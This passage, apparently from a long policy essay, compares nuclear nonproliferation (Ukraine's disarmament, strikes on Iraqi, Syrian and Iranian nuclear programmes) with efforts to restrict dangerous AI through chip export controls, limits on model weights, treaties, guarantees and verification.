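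The Marginal Revolution post *John Mearsheimer on Ukraine and nuclear weapons, in 1993* (March 2014) called Mearsheimer's article prescient. He was right about the danger and the missing guarantee. But he predicted that Ukraine would probably keep its weapons whatever other states said, and it agreed to give them up about six months after the article appeared. Ukraine's decision is a serious failure for any theory that looks only at a state's own fears, because Ukraine was frightened, had a stronger neighbour and no ally, and still gave up the world's third-largest arsenal.

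In his rebuttal, *The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, Steven Miller conceded that the arguments for a Ukrainian bomb were not easily dismissed. Later critics have mostly disputed that Ukraine could have kept its arsenal and otherwise developed as it did. Pifer argues that a nuclear-armed Ukraine would have lost its partnerships with the United States and NATO, along with Western aid and cheap international loans, while its economy was shrinking fast. Budjeryn found no widespread fear in Kyiv in the early 1990s that Russia would launch a major war. She still thinks giving up the weapons was the right decision at the time.

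These replies are convincing about 1994, but they do not show that Russia would have attacked a nuclear-armed Ukraine in 2022. A working arsenal would probably have made Russia more careful, though it might not have prevented every attack. Nuclear weapons did not stop Argentina from seizing the Falkland Islands from Britain, or Ukrainian troops from entering Russia's Kursk region in 2024. The harder problem for Ukraine would have been turning what it had in 1993 into a working arsenal without provoking the invasion that the arsenal was supposed to prevent.

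Many Ukrainians now regret the decision. Sinovets and Budjeryn report that support for restoring nuclear status reached 49.3 percent in late 2014, compared with an earlier high of 33 percent in 1994. Members of parliament proposed leaving the NPT in 2014, but Ukraine stayed in. In October 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine needed either nuclear weapons or an alliance such as NATO, then said it was not planning to build any nuclear weapons. On the Budapest Memorandum's anniversary in December 2025, the foreign minister said Ukraine no longer trusted "empty pledges", according to Euromaidan Press' *We do not trust empty pledges anymore* (2025).

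Russia's war against Ukraine has made it harder to persuade any state with a dangerous neighbour to give up nuclear weapons. Written assurances did not protect Ukraine, and Russia's nuclear weapons helped to keep American troops out of the war. South Africa's example offers such a state little reassurance, because South Africa disarmed after its main enemy had agreed to withdraw. A government in Ukraine's position would now have good reason to demand allied troops or a defence treaty before giving up any warheads.

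## Can military strikes and sabotage keep a state from the bomb?

Ukraine risked a Russian attack if it tried to keep its warheads. Some governments that sought a bomb were attacked, so the list of nuclear states may be short partly because enemies stopped a few others that wanted the bomb and could have built it. Six of the projects begun since 1970 on Hymans's list ended without a weapon, and foreign aircraft bombed the nuclear plants of only two of those states, Iraq and Syria. Force therefore directly explains few of the failures, though fear of it may explain more. Iran, which Israel and the United States have attacked since June 2025, is a much harder test.

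### When states attack nuclear plants

Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. They found that peacetime attacks only modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks did less, because the bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important plants were. In 1991, for example, the United States did not bomb some Iraqi plants because it did not know they existed.

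By 2012, Israel had carried out the only two peacetime strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*. Two cases are too few to show how well such strikes usually work, and both were easy ones. Iraq and Syria each had a single main plant, and neither was close to a bomb, as Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Governments also tend to attack when they expect to succeed, so the record probably overstates what a strike would do to a larger programme. Kreps and Fuhrmann add that strikes work best long before a threat is imminent, when international law gives them the least support.

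Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, also looked at attacks that governments seriously considered between 1941 and 2000. They found that governments act when a rival's bomb would greatly threaten them, and that the prospect of retaliation or condemnation does not deter them. This is a problem for Debs and Monteiro's theory, which depends on how much an attack would harm the attacker.

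Fuhrmann's case histories suggest that the expected consequences of an attack matter more to governments than the statistics imply. President Kennedy considered destroying China's nuclear plants, possibly with Taiwanese saboteurs or tactical nuclear weapons, but the United States judged the military consequences too serious. In the 1980s Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute, partly because officials feared international condemnation. China and Pakistan both later built the bomb. The dataset counts governments that held back as having considered an attack, so an analysis that groups them with actual attackers could easily miss the consequences that deterred them.

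### Did bombing Osirak delay Iraq or spur it on?

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq, before it started operating. The former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak claimed that the raid had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, argued that even a short delay was enough, because it kept Saddam Hussein from having a bomb by the 1991 Gulf War, after which sanctions and inspections took over.

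Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, doubts that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor delayed an Iraqi bomb by much. Iraq had asked France for a reactor better suited to making plutonium, and France had refused. Estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have made in a year ranged from about 1 kilogram (the CIA) to 8 kilograms (Israel), and a bomb takes several kilograms. French technicians worked at the site and reported daily. France also controlled the fuel, so it could have stopped the reactor if it had caught Iraq cheating.

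Supporters of the raid answered that Iraq could have obstructed the inspectors, as it had for a few months in 1980. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed then and that inspectors later accounted for all the fuel. This is a fairly good reply. The IAEA did miss Iraq's weapons programme later in the 1980s, but that programme used secret plants rather than a known reactor like Osirak.

Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources to argue that the raid had mixed effects. It forced Iraq to switch from making plutonium to enriching uranium, a slower route. But it also led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, and ten years later the country was close to having a bomb.

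Reiter contradicts part of this, reporting that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon. If so, the raid did not create Iraq's ambition. CNAS (2012) offers a plausible way to reconcile the two accounts, which is that Saddam wanted a bomb eventually and hoped Osirak would help, but had not yet launched a full programme. Braut-Hegghammer calls the Iraqi effort before the raid "directionless and disorganized", and the raid gave it direction and far more money.

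Some defenders of the raid deny that it spurred Iraq on. Amos Yadlin, one of the Israeli pilots and later head of Israeli military intelligence, wrote that the Iraqi and Syrian programmes "were never fully resumed" after the attacks. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* rightly objects that this claim leaves out what Iraq did in secret after 1981.

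How much harm the raid did depends on how well that programme worked. Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, agrees that the bombing was the catalyst but argues that Iraq's own mismanagement ruined the programme and that Iraq was nowhere near a bomb in 1991. The Iraqi record supports him, since the programme had made no highly enriched uranium. But Israel could not have counted on Saddam to manage his scientists badly, and a better-run state might have responded to the raid by building a weapon. Ending Iraq's programme took a much larger war in 1991 and inspectors with the power to find and dismantle what the bombers had missed.

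### Syria's reactor and Iran's centrifuges

Israel's second raid worked better. In September 2007 its aircraft bombed a reactor at al-Kibar that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help. Israel had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it, but he refused because he feared "severe blowback". The raid provoked little blowback, and few governments condemned it. Syria bulldozed the site and is not known to have built another reactor.

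Syria relied on a foreign supplier and had no second plant, so it had little to rebuild with. Israel also said nothing publicly about the raid for more than ten years, which made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad not to retaliate. The raid destroyed the reactor, but nobody knows whether Syria would otherwise have built a bomb. Syria also needed a plant to separate plutonium, and American intelligence had not found one. The civil war that began in 2011 would also have disrupted almost any programme.

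Sabotage gives the target even less reason to retaliate, since the attacker can deny it. Stuxnet, a computer virus that became public in 2010, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Analysts estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. American officials reportedly thought it had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. That seems too high, because Iran replaced the machines and its output of enriched uranium did not fall.

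Stuxnet was one of several forms of sabotage used against Iran. Montgomery thinks sabotage and export controls do the most damage to a country that has trouble making its own parts, as Iran did at first. Killing scientists may have helped Iran recruit new ones. Hymans cites reports that many students at Iran's best universities switched to nuclear subjects after the murder of a young chemical engineer. The reports may be exaggerated, but Iraq's scientists reacted similarly after the strike on Osirak.

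### Iran's programme up to 2025

Iran's nuclear programme began under the Shah, and Ayatollah Khomeini froze much of it for some years after 1979. Iraq repeatedly bombed two unfinished power reactors at Bushehr between 1984 and 1988, and Farago writes that the German builder refused to resume work while the Iran-Iraq War lasted. During those years Iran turned to A. Q. Khan for centrifuges, which are much easier to hide than a reactor. The war gave Iran other reasons to want centrifuges, so the bombing may not have caused the shift to them.

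The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organized weapons programme until 2003. Iran denies this, and Israel believes weapons research continued afterwards. In 2009 Iran admitted it had a secret enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom.

In a 2015 deal with the United States and five other powers, Iran agreed to cut back its nuclear programme for ten to fifteen years and accept strict inspections in return for sanctions relief. The deal lengthened the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon from a few months to about a year. Donald Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, arguing that the deal only postponed a confrontation and ignored Iran's missiles and its armed allies abroad. Iran then expanded enrichment. By 2023 American officials thought it could make the material for one weapon in one or two weeks and finish the rest of the weapon in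 several months to a year.

By June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi said this could be enough for up to ten bombs. Yet American intelligence consistently judged that Iran was not building a weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons*.

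### The attacks and the missing uranium

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press implied, partly because Iran and Israel had never fought a war directly. The two countries exchanged fire twice in 2024. Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the 12-day war by bombing enrichment plants, including Fordow. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating.

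The day before the war, Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June but had to cancel. They still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The IAEA (2025) reported that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. This war also damaged nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In June Grossi said that inspectors would get into the enrichment sites under an interim deal between Iran and the United States (Pandey, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites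 Will Resume*, 2026).

IAEA inspectors had not got in by late November. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the Bushehr power plant was the only site they had inspected in the previous quarter. Iran told the agency that month that it could not discuss monitoring while President Trump was threatening further attacks, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026). It also affirmed its "firm commitment" to resume safeguards once conditions allowed.

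EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the estimate of 440.9 kilograms is for the stock on 13 June 2025, and that the IAEA cannot establish its present size, composition or location. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month.

Fuhrmann and Kreps had given three reasons why bombing Iran was unlikely to work. Iran's plants were scattered, some were probably secret, and the country had enough experts to rebuild without much foreign help. The scattered plants proved less of an obstacle than Fuhrmann and Kreps expected. Before the United States joined the attacks, the Arms Control Association forecast a slight setback. That forecast looks too low, because seventeen months later Iran had no enrichment plant known to be working. Secret plants remain a problem. If Iran can still reach its enriched uranium,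 it already has most of the hardest ingredient of a bomb and would need far less enrichment capacity than it lost. The attacks also left the IAEA unable to monitor that uranium, whereas inspectors gained access in Iraq after the 1991 war.

### Why did Iran stay short of a weapon for so long?

Hymans dates Iran's weapons project to 1985, so by his count it had run for 40 years without producing a bomb when Israel attacked. Poor organization and trouble with Khan's centrifuges explain much of the slow start. Hymans also suspects that the best Iranian scientists were reluctant to build a bomb for the clerics, though he admits the evidence is circumstantial. In January 2013 even Israeli intelligence, which he thinks was prone to false alarms, pushed back its estimate of when Iran could have a bomb.

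This explanation fits the later years badly. Iran began enriching to 60 percent in 2021 and stayed at that level for four years, although it could probably have made weapons-grade material within weeks. Even if the rest of the weapon had taken a year, as the slower American estimate implied, Iran had time to finish one and evidently chose not to. The 2015 agreement is further evidence of choice, since Iran gave up much of its capacity in exchange for sanctions relief, which shows that a large programme could be useful to it without a bomb.

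Fear of attack may have been one reason for that choice. Iran apparently stopped its organized weapons work in 2003, the year the United States invaded Iraq over a suspected weapons programme. The invasion also removed Saddam Hussein, whose war against Iran had led it to revive its nuclear programme. Iran therefore had more to fear from building a bomb and less need for one, and the date of the halt is not enough to tell which mattered more.

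Iran's behaviour after 2018 suggests that fear was only part of the reason. A government concerned mainly with avoiding an attack would hardly have enriched uranium to 60 percent, which alarmed its enemies and had little civilian use. Iran more likely wanted bargaining power and the option of a bomb, and thought it could have both without provoking a war. But it was eventually attacked, as Debs and Monteiro's theory predicts for a weak state that has no great-power protector and does not give up its nuclear programme. The theory explains the timing less well, because the attack came more than twenty years after the enrichment plant at Natanz became public knowledge.

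The attacks have weakened one motive for restraint. Iran's enemies attacked it even though it had stopped short of a bomb, while no one has attacked nuclear-armed North Korea. Iran's new leaders may conclude that they need a weapon, or that any attempt to build one would provoke more strikes. Until inspectors find the uranium, outsiders have little way of knowing which conclusion the leaders have drawn.

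## Does AI have a bottleneck comparable to fissile material?

The IAEA has lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, but it was able to estimate how many kilograms Iran had before the attacks. Nobody can give such a figure for dangerous AI capabilities. Governments that want to restrict these capabilities have to control an input used to produce them, and the United States has mostly chosen advanced chips. How well these controls can work depends on how closely chips resemble fissile material.

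### What makes fissile material easy to count

Outside a reactor, the amount of each form of uranium or plutonium stays the same, as Acton, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, explains. Inspectors can therefore check an enrichment plant with simple bookkeeping:

uranium-235 going in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste

If the two sides differ by more than measurement error, someone may have diverted material. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for a bomb, so it is fairly easy to estimate how many weapons a given amount could make. The method is imperfect because inspectors can measure only samples and cannot count material they don't know about. It is easier to monitor the material because few countries make it. When Acton wrote, only 15 states had an enrichment or reprocessing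 plant.

### How the inputs to AI compare

An AI company trains a model by using specialized chips to process huge amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The table compares fissile material with the inputs to training and the finished weights.

| Input | Scarce? | Visible? | Countable? | Hard to copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Yes | Reactors are, centrifuges much less so | Yes, by mass | Yes |
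| Advanced chips | Yes | In large data centres | Roughly, from sales | Yes |
| Energy | In some places | At large sites | Yes | Every country can generate it |
| Data | Specialized data only | No | Poorly | No |
| Skilled staff | Yes | Partly | Poorly | Slow to train, but free to move |
| Finished weights | Only while secret | No | No | No |

Chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's best AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Kemp thinks nearly any state can now build a basic centrifuge, but very few could build a factory for advanced chips. Outsiders can also count chips fairly well from sales. *Our latest work*, a list of findings from the American research group Epoch AI, includes an estimate that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026.

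Danger is much harder to estimate from a number of chips than from a quantity of fissile material. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because running agents depends on memory and the links between chips as well as speed. Better software also gets more out of the same chips.

Chips also lose their value, whereas plutonium made in a reactor of 1950s design still works in a bomb. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a stockpile equal to one quarter's sales today would equal only 16 percent of a quarter's sales in two years. In Horowitz's terms, a stock of chips ages more like a battleship than a nuclear programme. This helps those enforcing the controls, because smugglers have to keep bringing in newer chips to keep up.

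The largest AI data centres draw nearly a gigawatt of electricity, about as much as a million American homes, so satellites and utility records can reveal them. But electricity is hard to restrict because no group of suppliers controls it.

The most useful data are secret rather than scarce. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data. Skilled staff are scarce, and much of what they know is tacit, as it was for centrifuge engineers. But they change employers, and companies in several countries now have teams that can train a strong model.

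The comparison with fissile material fails for model weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief can copy it without removing the original, so an inspector would find nothing missing. If a company publishes the weights, anyone can download them, and no government can get every copy back.

The United States tried to regulate model weights as an export. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *AI Diffusion Rule*, which covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. In the rule, BIS warned cloud companies that weights could easily end up in a forbidden country "due to their digital nature". BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, and it has since formally repealed the rule, according to Gayed (2026), in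 *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*.

### Three different costs

People debating whether AI will spread often confuse the cost of developing a frontier model, the cost of reproducing its abilities later and the cost of running a copy.

Developing a frontier model is expensive, and Epoch AI finds that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, it spends more in a year than the Manhattan Project cost in today's prices, although much of the money goes on serving customers.

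An AI system's abilities should cost less to reproduce later. The second team knows that they can be achieved, has better chips and can read whatever the first team published. Later nuclear programmes had some of these advantages too.

A state needs as much fissile material for each new bomb as it did for its first. AI differs because a company that has trained a model can copy it for almost nothing, and then pays only for the chips and electricity that each copy uses.

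### What a 13-fold fall in price means

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games at different dates. The price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, which leaves 53 percent of it each time:

0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 ≈ 0.08, or about one-thirteenth after a year

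In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did the same for 0.04 cents a question.

This measures the cost of running a model. It does not directly measure the cost of training one, which is rising. Rates also vary widely around the average. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games. They fell 75-fold a year when a score had just been reached, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Estimates from other methods differ even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another.

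A test score is also an imperfect guide to harm. Breaking into a company's network takes many steps, and a model that answers each exam question cheaply may still fail at the whole job. Companies may also be selling some answers below cost. Even so, the downward trend in price is clear enough to matter. If a harmful project needed $1 million of model use today and the price fell at the average rate, the same use would cost about $77,000 next year and $6,000 the year after.

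A lower price helps only people who can get access. A company that runs its model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious customers and close their accounts. It loses that control if it publishes the weights, or if someone else publishes an equally good model.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. For each open model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well on a common index to when the open model's weights were released. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after a Claude model from Anthropic had reached its level. For the other major open models he covers, the gap ranged from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 175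 days for Amazon's Ergo.

By 3 December the gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro had grown to 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The gap is therefore smallest on the day an open model is released. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, reports gaps of about four months on two other measures, one of them based on the length of the tasks a model can complete.

None of these figures measures how far open models are from the leading companies' unreleased models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with such models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) also warns against using one set of benchmarks for every period, since each benchmark suits a particular era. Once the best models get nearly everything right on an old test, it can make a trailing model look closer to them than it is.

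The lag also leaves out the cost of catching up. Moonshot may have spent a great deal to catch up in 64 days, and neither Raschka's figures nor Roodman and Bye's can show how much. The cost of reproducing a frontier model is probably the most useful number for a policy of denial, but it has the least public evidence.

### Chip controls in December 2026

American exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. They also need one to send the chips to a company anywhere in the world whose parent is Chinese. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) reports that this second requirement dates from November 2023 and that the Bureau of Industry and Security restated it in May 2026.

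In 2026 the United States relaxed these controls in one respect and tightened them in another. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the government would refuse licences to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, and officials would instead judge each application separately. The exporter had to show that its sales would not cause shortages for American customers, and total shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of shipments to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory also had to test a sample from each shipment.

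Few of these chips seem to have arrived, at least at first. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) covers licences granted between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records show only that the chips were approved, not whether they were shipped. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that only a very small quantity had reached China. According to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

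Until 19 November, a Chinese company could rent restricted chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre without importing any. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre using these chips now needs a licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Exporters also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer's parent company is American. Businesses with existing arrangements have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

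Nuclear suppliers never had to close a gap like this one, because enriched uranium has to be physically shipped, whereas computing power can be used over the internet. The new rule depends on data centres knowing who their customers are, and a customer's identity is harder to check than a shipment at a port.

### Smuggling, distillation and Chinese progress

AIAIAI.FYI reports an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip industry, that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, that is roughly a million chips. This is one firm's figure and may be well off, but there are other signs of large leaks. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and the company Megaspeed,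 and reports that some of the chips may have gone to China.

A leak does less damage to chip controls than to nuclear ones. Eight kilograms of missing plutonium could turn a country into a nuclear power, while a few thousand missing chips add only slightly to a national total of hundreds of thousands or more. Chip controls can therefore fail often and still leave a country with much less computing power than it wants.

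China appears to have less AI computing capacity than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese chips, has only 7 percent of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Comparing two sites does not measure the gap between the two countries, but it suggests that Chinese chips are so far a poor substitute for US-designed ones.

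Yet the best Chinese open model was 64 days behind when it came out. Part of the explanation may be distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's outputs. The new model learns from millions of worked answers instead of having to work out how to solve hard problems from scratch. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, showed how well this works in January 2025, when it used about 800,000 examples, drawn largely from its R1 model, to improve several much smaller models. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

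Urenco, the European enrichment consortium, supplies centrifuges to plants in France and the United States under what Acton calls a "black box" arrangement, in which the operator never learns the design. AI companies similarly sell a model's answers but keep its weights secret. However, a large enough collection of those answers can help a buyer train a rival model, whereas enriched uranium doesn't reveal how to build a centrifuge.

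Outsiders cannot tell how much of Chinese developers' progress came from distillation, smuggled or rented chips, or their own engineering, though all three probably contributed. Despite a large shortage of chips, these developers have produced strong models soon after American ones. The shortage probably matters more for how many copies of a model they can run at once and how many experiments they can do.

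### Armies and individuals

Horowitz's 2018 article compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine, which made many weapons possible without being weapons themselves. By his measure of financial intensity, AI should spread much faster than the bomb because businesses and consumers pay for most of its development, as they did with railways. Commercial AI can also have military uses. For example, a model that checks a bank's software for flaws can look for flaws in someone else's. An army can therefore buy much of what it needs. His theory implies that leads will last longer in military systems with no commercial counterpart, such as software for directing a battle.

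An army that buys a model still has to connect it to its own data, test it, decide which orders it may influence and retrain the officers who work with it. In November 2026, Epoch AI had six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, do some of its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. So people still have a lot to organize. Montgomery expects tacit knowledge and weak institutions to limit the effects of digital technologies much as they limited the effects of centrifuges. If he is right, two armies could get very different results from the same model.

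A criminal who uses AI to break into computers needs no military doctrine or staff college. Horowitz expects cheap innovations that require little reorganization to spread fastest, but his book gives no historical example of one. Misuse of AI by individuals may be the first good example. Such misuse also needs few chips. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

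Biological weapons are harder to judge. An attacker would need materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, which is hard to learn from written advice. AI might lower this barrier by helping a novice work out why a procedure failed, but the attacker would still need a laboratory.

Chip controls target states and large companies. They can limit how many AI agents a government runs, but they do almost nothing to restrict a person who downloads a finished model.

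### Using the delay, or trying to extend it

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, drew a similar conclusion in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She argued that a new capability is very expensive for its first developer, but the cost then falls so quickly that stopping the capability from spreading would require ever more intrusive control over ordinary computing. She calls the time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments to use it to prepare. For example, if a frontier model proved good at designing dangerous viruses, governments could tighten checks on synthetic DNA orders before open models caught up.

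Her argument about cost looks stronger now than when she made it. The weak point is the length of the buffer. Two to six months is enough to fix a flaw in a web browser, but probably not to replace old hospital computers or build a vaccine factory. Companies could lengthen the buffer by giving defenders access to their best models before anyone else, but only if they recognize the danger in time.

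The best reason for tighter denial is that each month that controls delay a rival or an open release is another month to prepare, so denial and preparation need not compete. Denial matters most where no good defence exists. It may also matter if the danger comes from scale, since a government with ten times as many chips can run about ten times as many copies of a hacking agent. Supporters can fairly add that the controls so far have had a large loophole for rented chips, so their results show little about what strict controls would achieve.

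Strict controls sacrifice the influence a seller gains from exports. Montgomery points out that exports can make a buyer dependent, discourage it from developing its own industry and let the seller monitor what it does. China is already building data centres around Huawei's chips. Chip rules also wouldn't stop a company that already has enough chips from publishing its weights. Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

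Developers can also try to keep a model from learning a dangerous ability. Moonshot, for example, removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but anyone with the weights and suitable data can try to train the ability back in.

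## Could agreements, guarantees and threats restrain demand for dangerous AI?

Chip controls and filtered training data can delay dangerous AI capabilities, but they don't make anyone want those capabilities less. To reduce that demand, governments could try the treaties, guarantees and threats that they used against the spread of nuclear weapons. This would be harder with AI, because almost every government and large company has a use for better AI, whereas most countries never had much use for a bomb.

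### Could a treaty trade restraint for civilian benefits?

The NPT can offer nuclear power in return for restraint because a country can run reactors on imported fuel without owning a centrifuge. Acton describes how the United States refused to share any nuclear technology between 1946 and 1954. It has since sold ordinary power reactors on conditions such as inspection, but for most of the period since 1976 it has avoided reprocessing used fuel and encouraged other countries to do the same.

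Conditional sales are the closest precedent for an AI treaty. Members could use the strongest models over the internet, under the developer's safeguards, if they agreed not to train such models themselves.

Some useful AI abilities are easier than others to separate from dangerous ones. A hospital doesn't need advice on making a virus more contagious, so a developer can refuse such requests from everyone except vetted laboratories. Hacking abilities are harder to separate, because defenders and attackers look for the same flaws. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper best known for proposing to deter rivals by sabotage, recommends spreading technologies that favour defenders and restricting those that could help attackers cause a catastrophe. The same hacking model can belong in both groups, because some defenders fix flaws much faster than others.

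*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from 2025, would ban large-scale training but let companies keep running existing services such as ChatGPT. Inspectors could limit the speed of the connections between chips, because a large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly and answering a customer's question does not.

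Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training rewards its successes, makes this harder to police. The model spends much of that training producing answers, which looks much like serving customers. The bargain would also get less attractive over time, because the treaty's members would give up every improvement that needs a large training run. NPT members, by contrast, can buy better reactors as engineers develop them.

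The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI, but not to limit what either country can build. In September 2026 they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). These talks could still matter later, since nuclear suppliers agreed on common rules only after the superpowers had begun to cooperate.

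### What could a guarantee offer?

A leading AI state could promise its allies a counterpart to the nuclear umbrella: access to its best models, early warning of software flaws those models find, and help if anyone attacks an ally with AI. An ally that believed the promise would have less reason to pay for its own frontier model.

The promise would address only part of allies' demand for AI. They also want AI companies for the income, jobs and taxes they bring, whereas no government expected nuclear weapons to earn back their cost.

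Allies would also have good reasons to doubt the promise. Withdrawing an army takes months and is visible to everyone, but a government could order a company to cut off a foreign customer in an afternoon. The provider might also read the ally's requests or quietly replace the model with a weaker one. If Lanoszka is right that allies judge a nuclear guarantee mainly by the troops on their soil, the counterpart in AI might be a data centre on the ally's territory that holds a copy of the model. The ally could then keep using the model after a quarrel, though the model would soon be outdated without updates. The leading state would have to guard the weights against theft, much as the United States had to keep control of the nuclear weapons it stationed in West Germany.

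Open-weight models further reduce the leading state's leverage. The United States could coerce Taiwan because Taiwan had no other protector. But an ally that loses access to the best American model can download one that is a few months behind, so the threat to cut it off has much less force. A guarantee also would not restrain China, the rival with the most capacity to build dangerous systems, because China would not entrust its security to American models.

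### What could inspectors check?

Any treaty would need a way to catch cheating. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed the record of nuclear inspections, treaties limiting American and Russian weapons, and test bans, which rely on an international network of 300 sensor stations. The strongest widely used system in each group had no known major failure. This is encouraging, but the evidence is thin because each system had faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. Earlier and weaker nuclear inspections repeatedly missed secret plants, including in Iraq.

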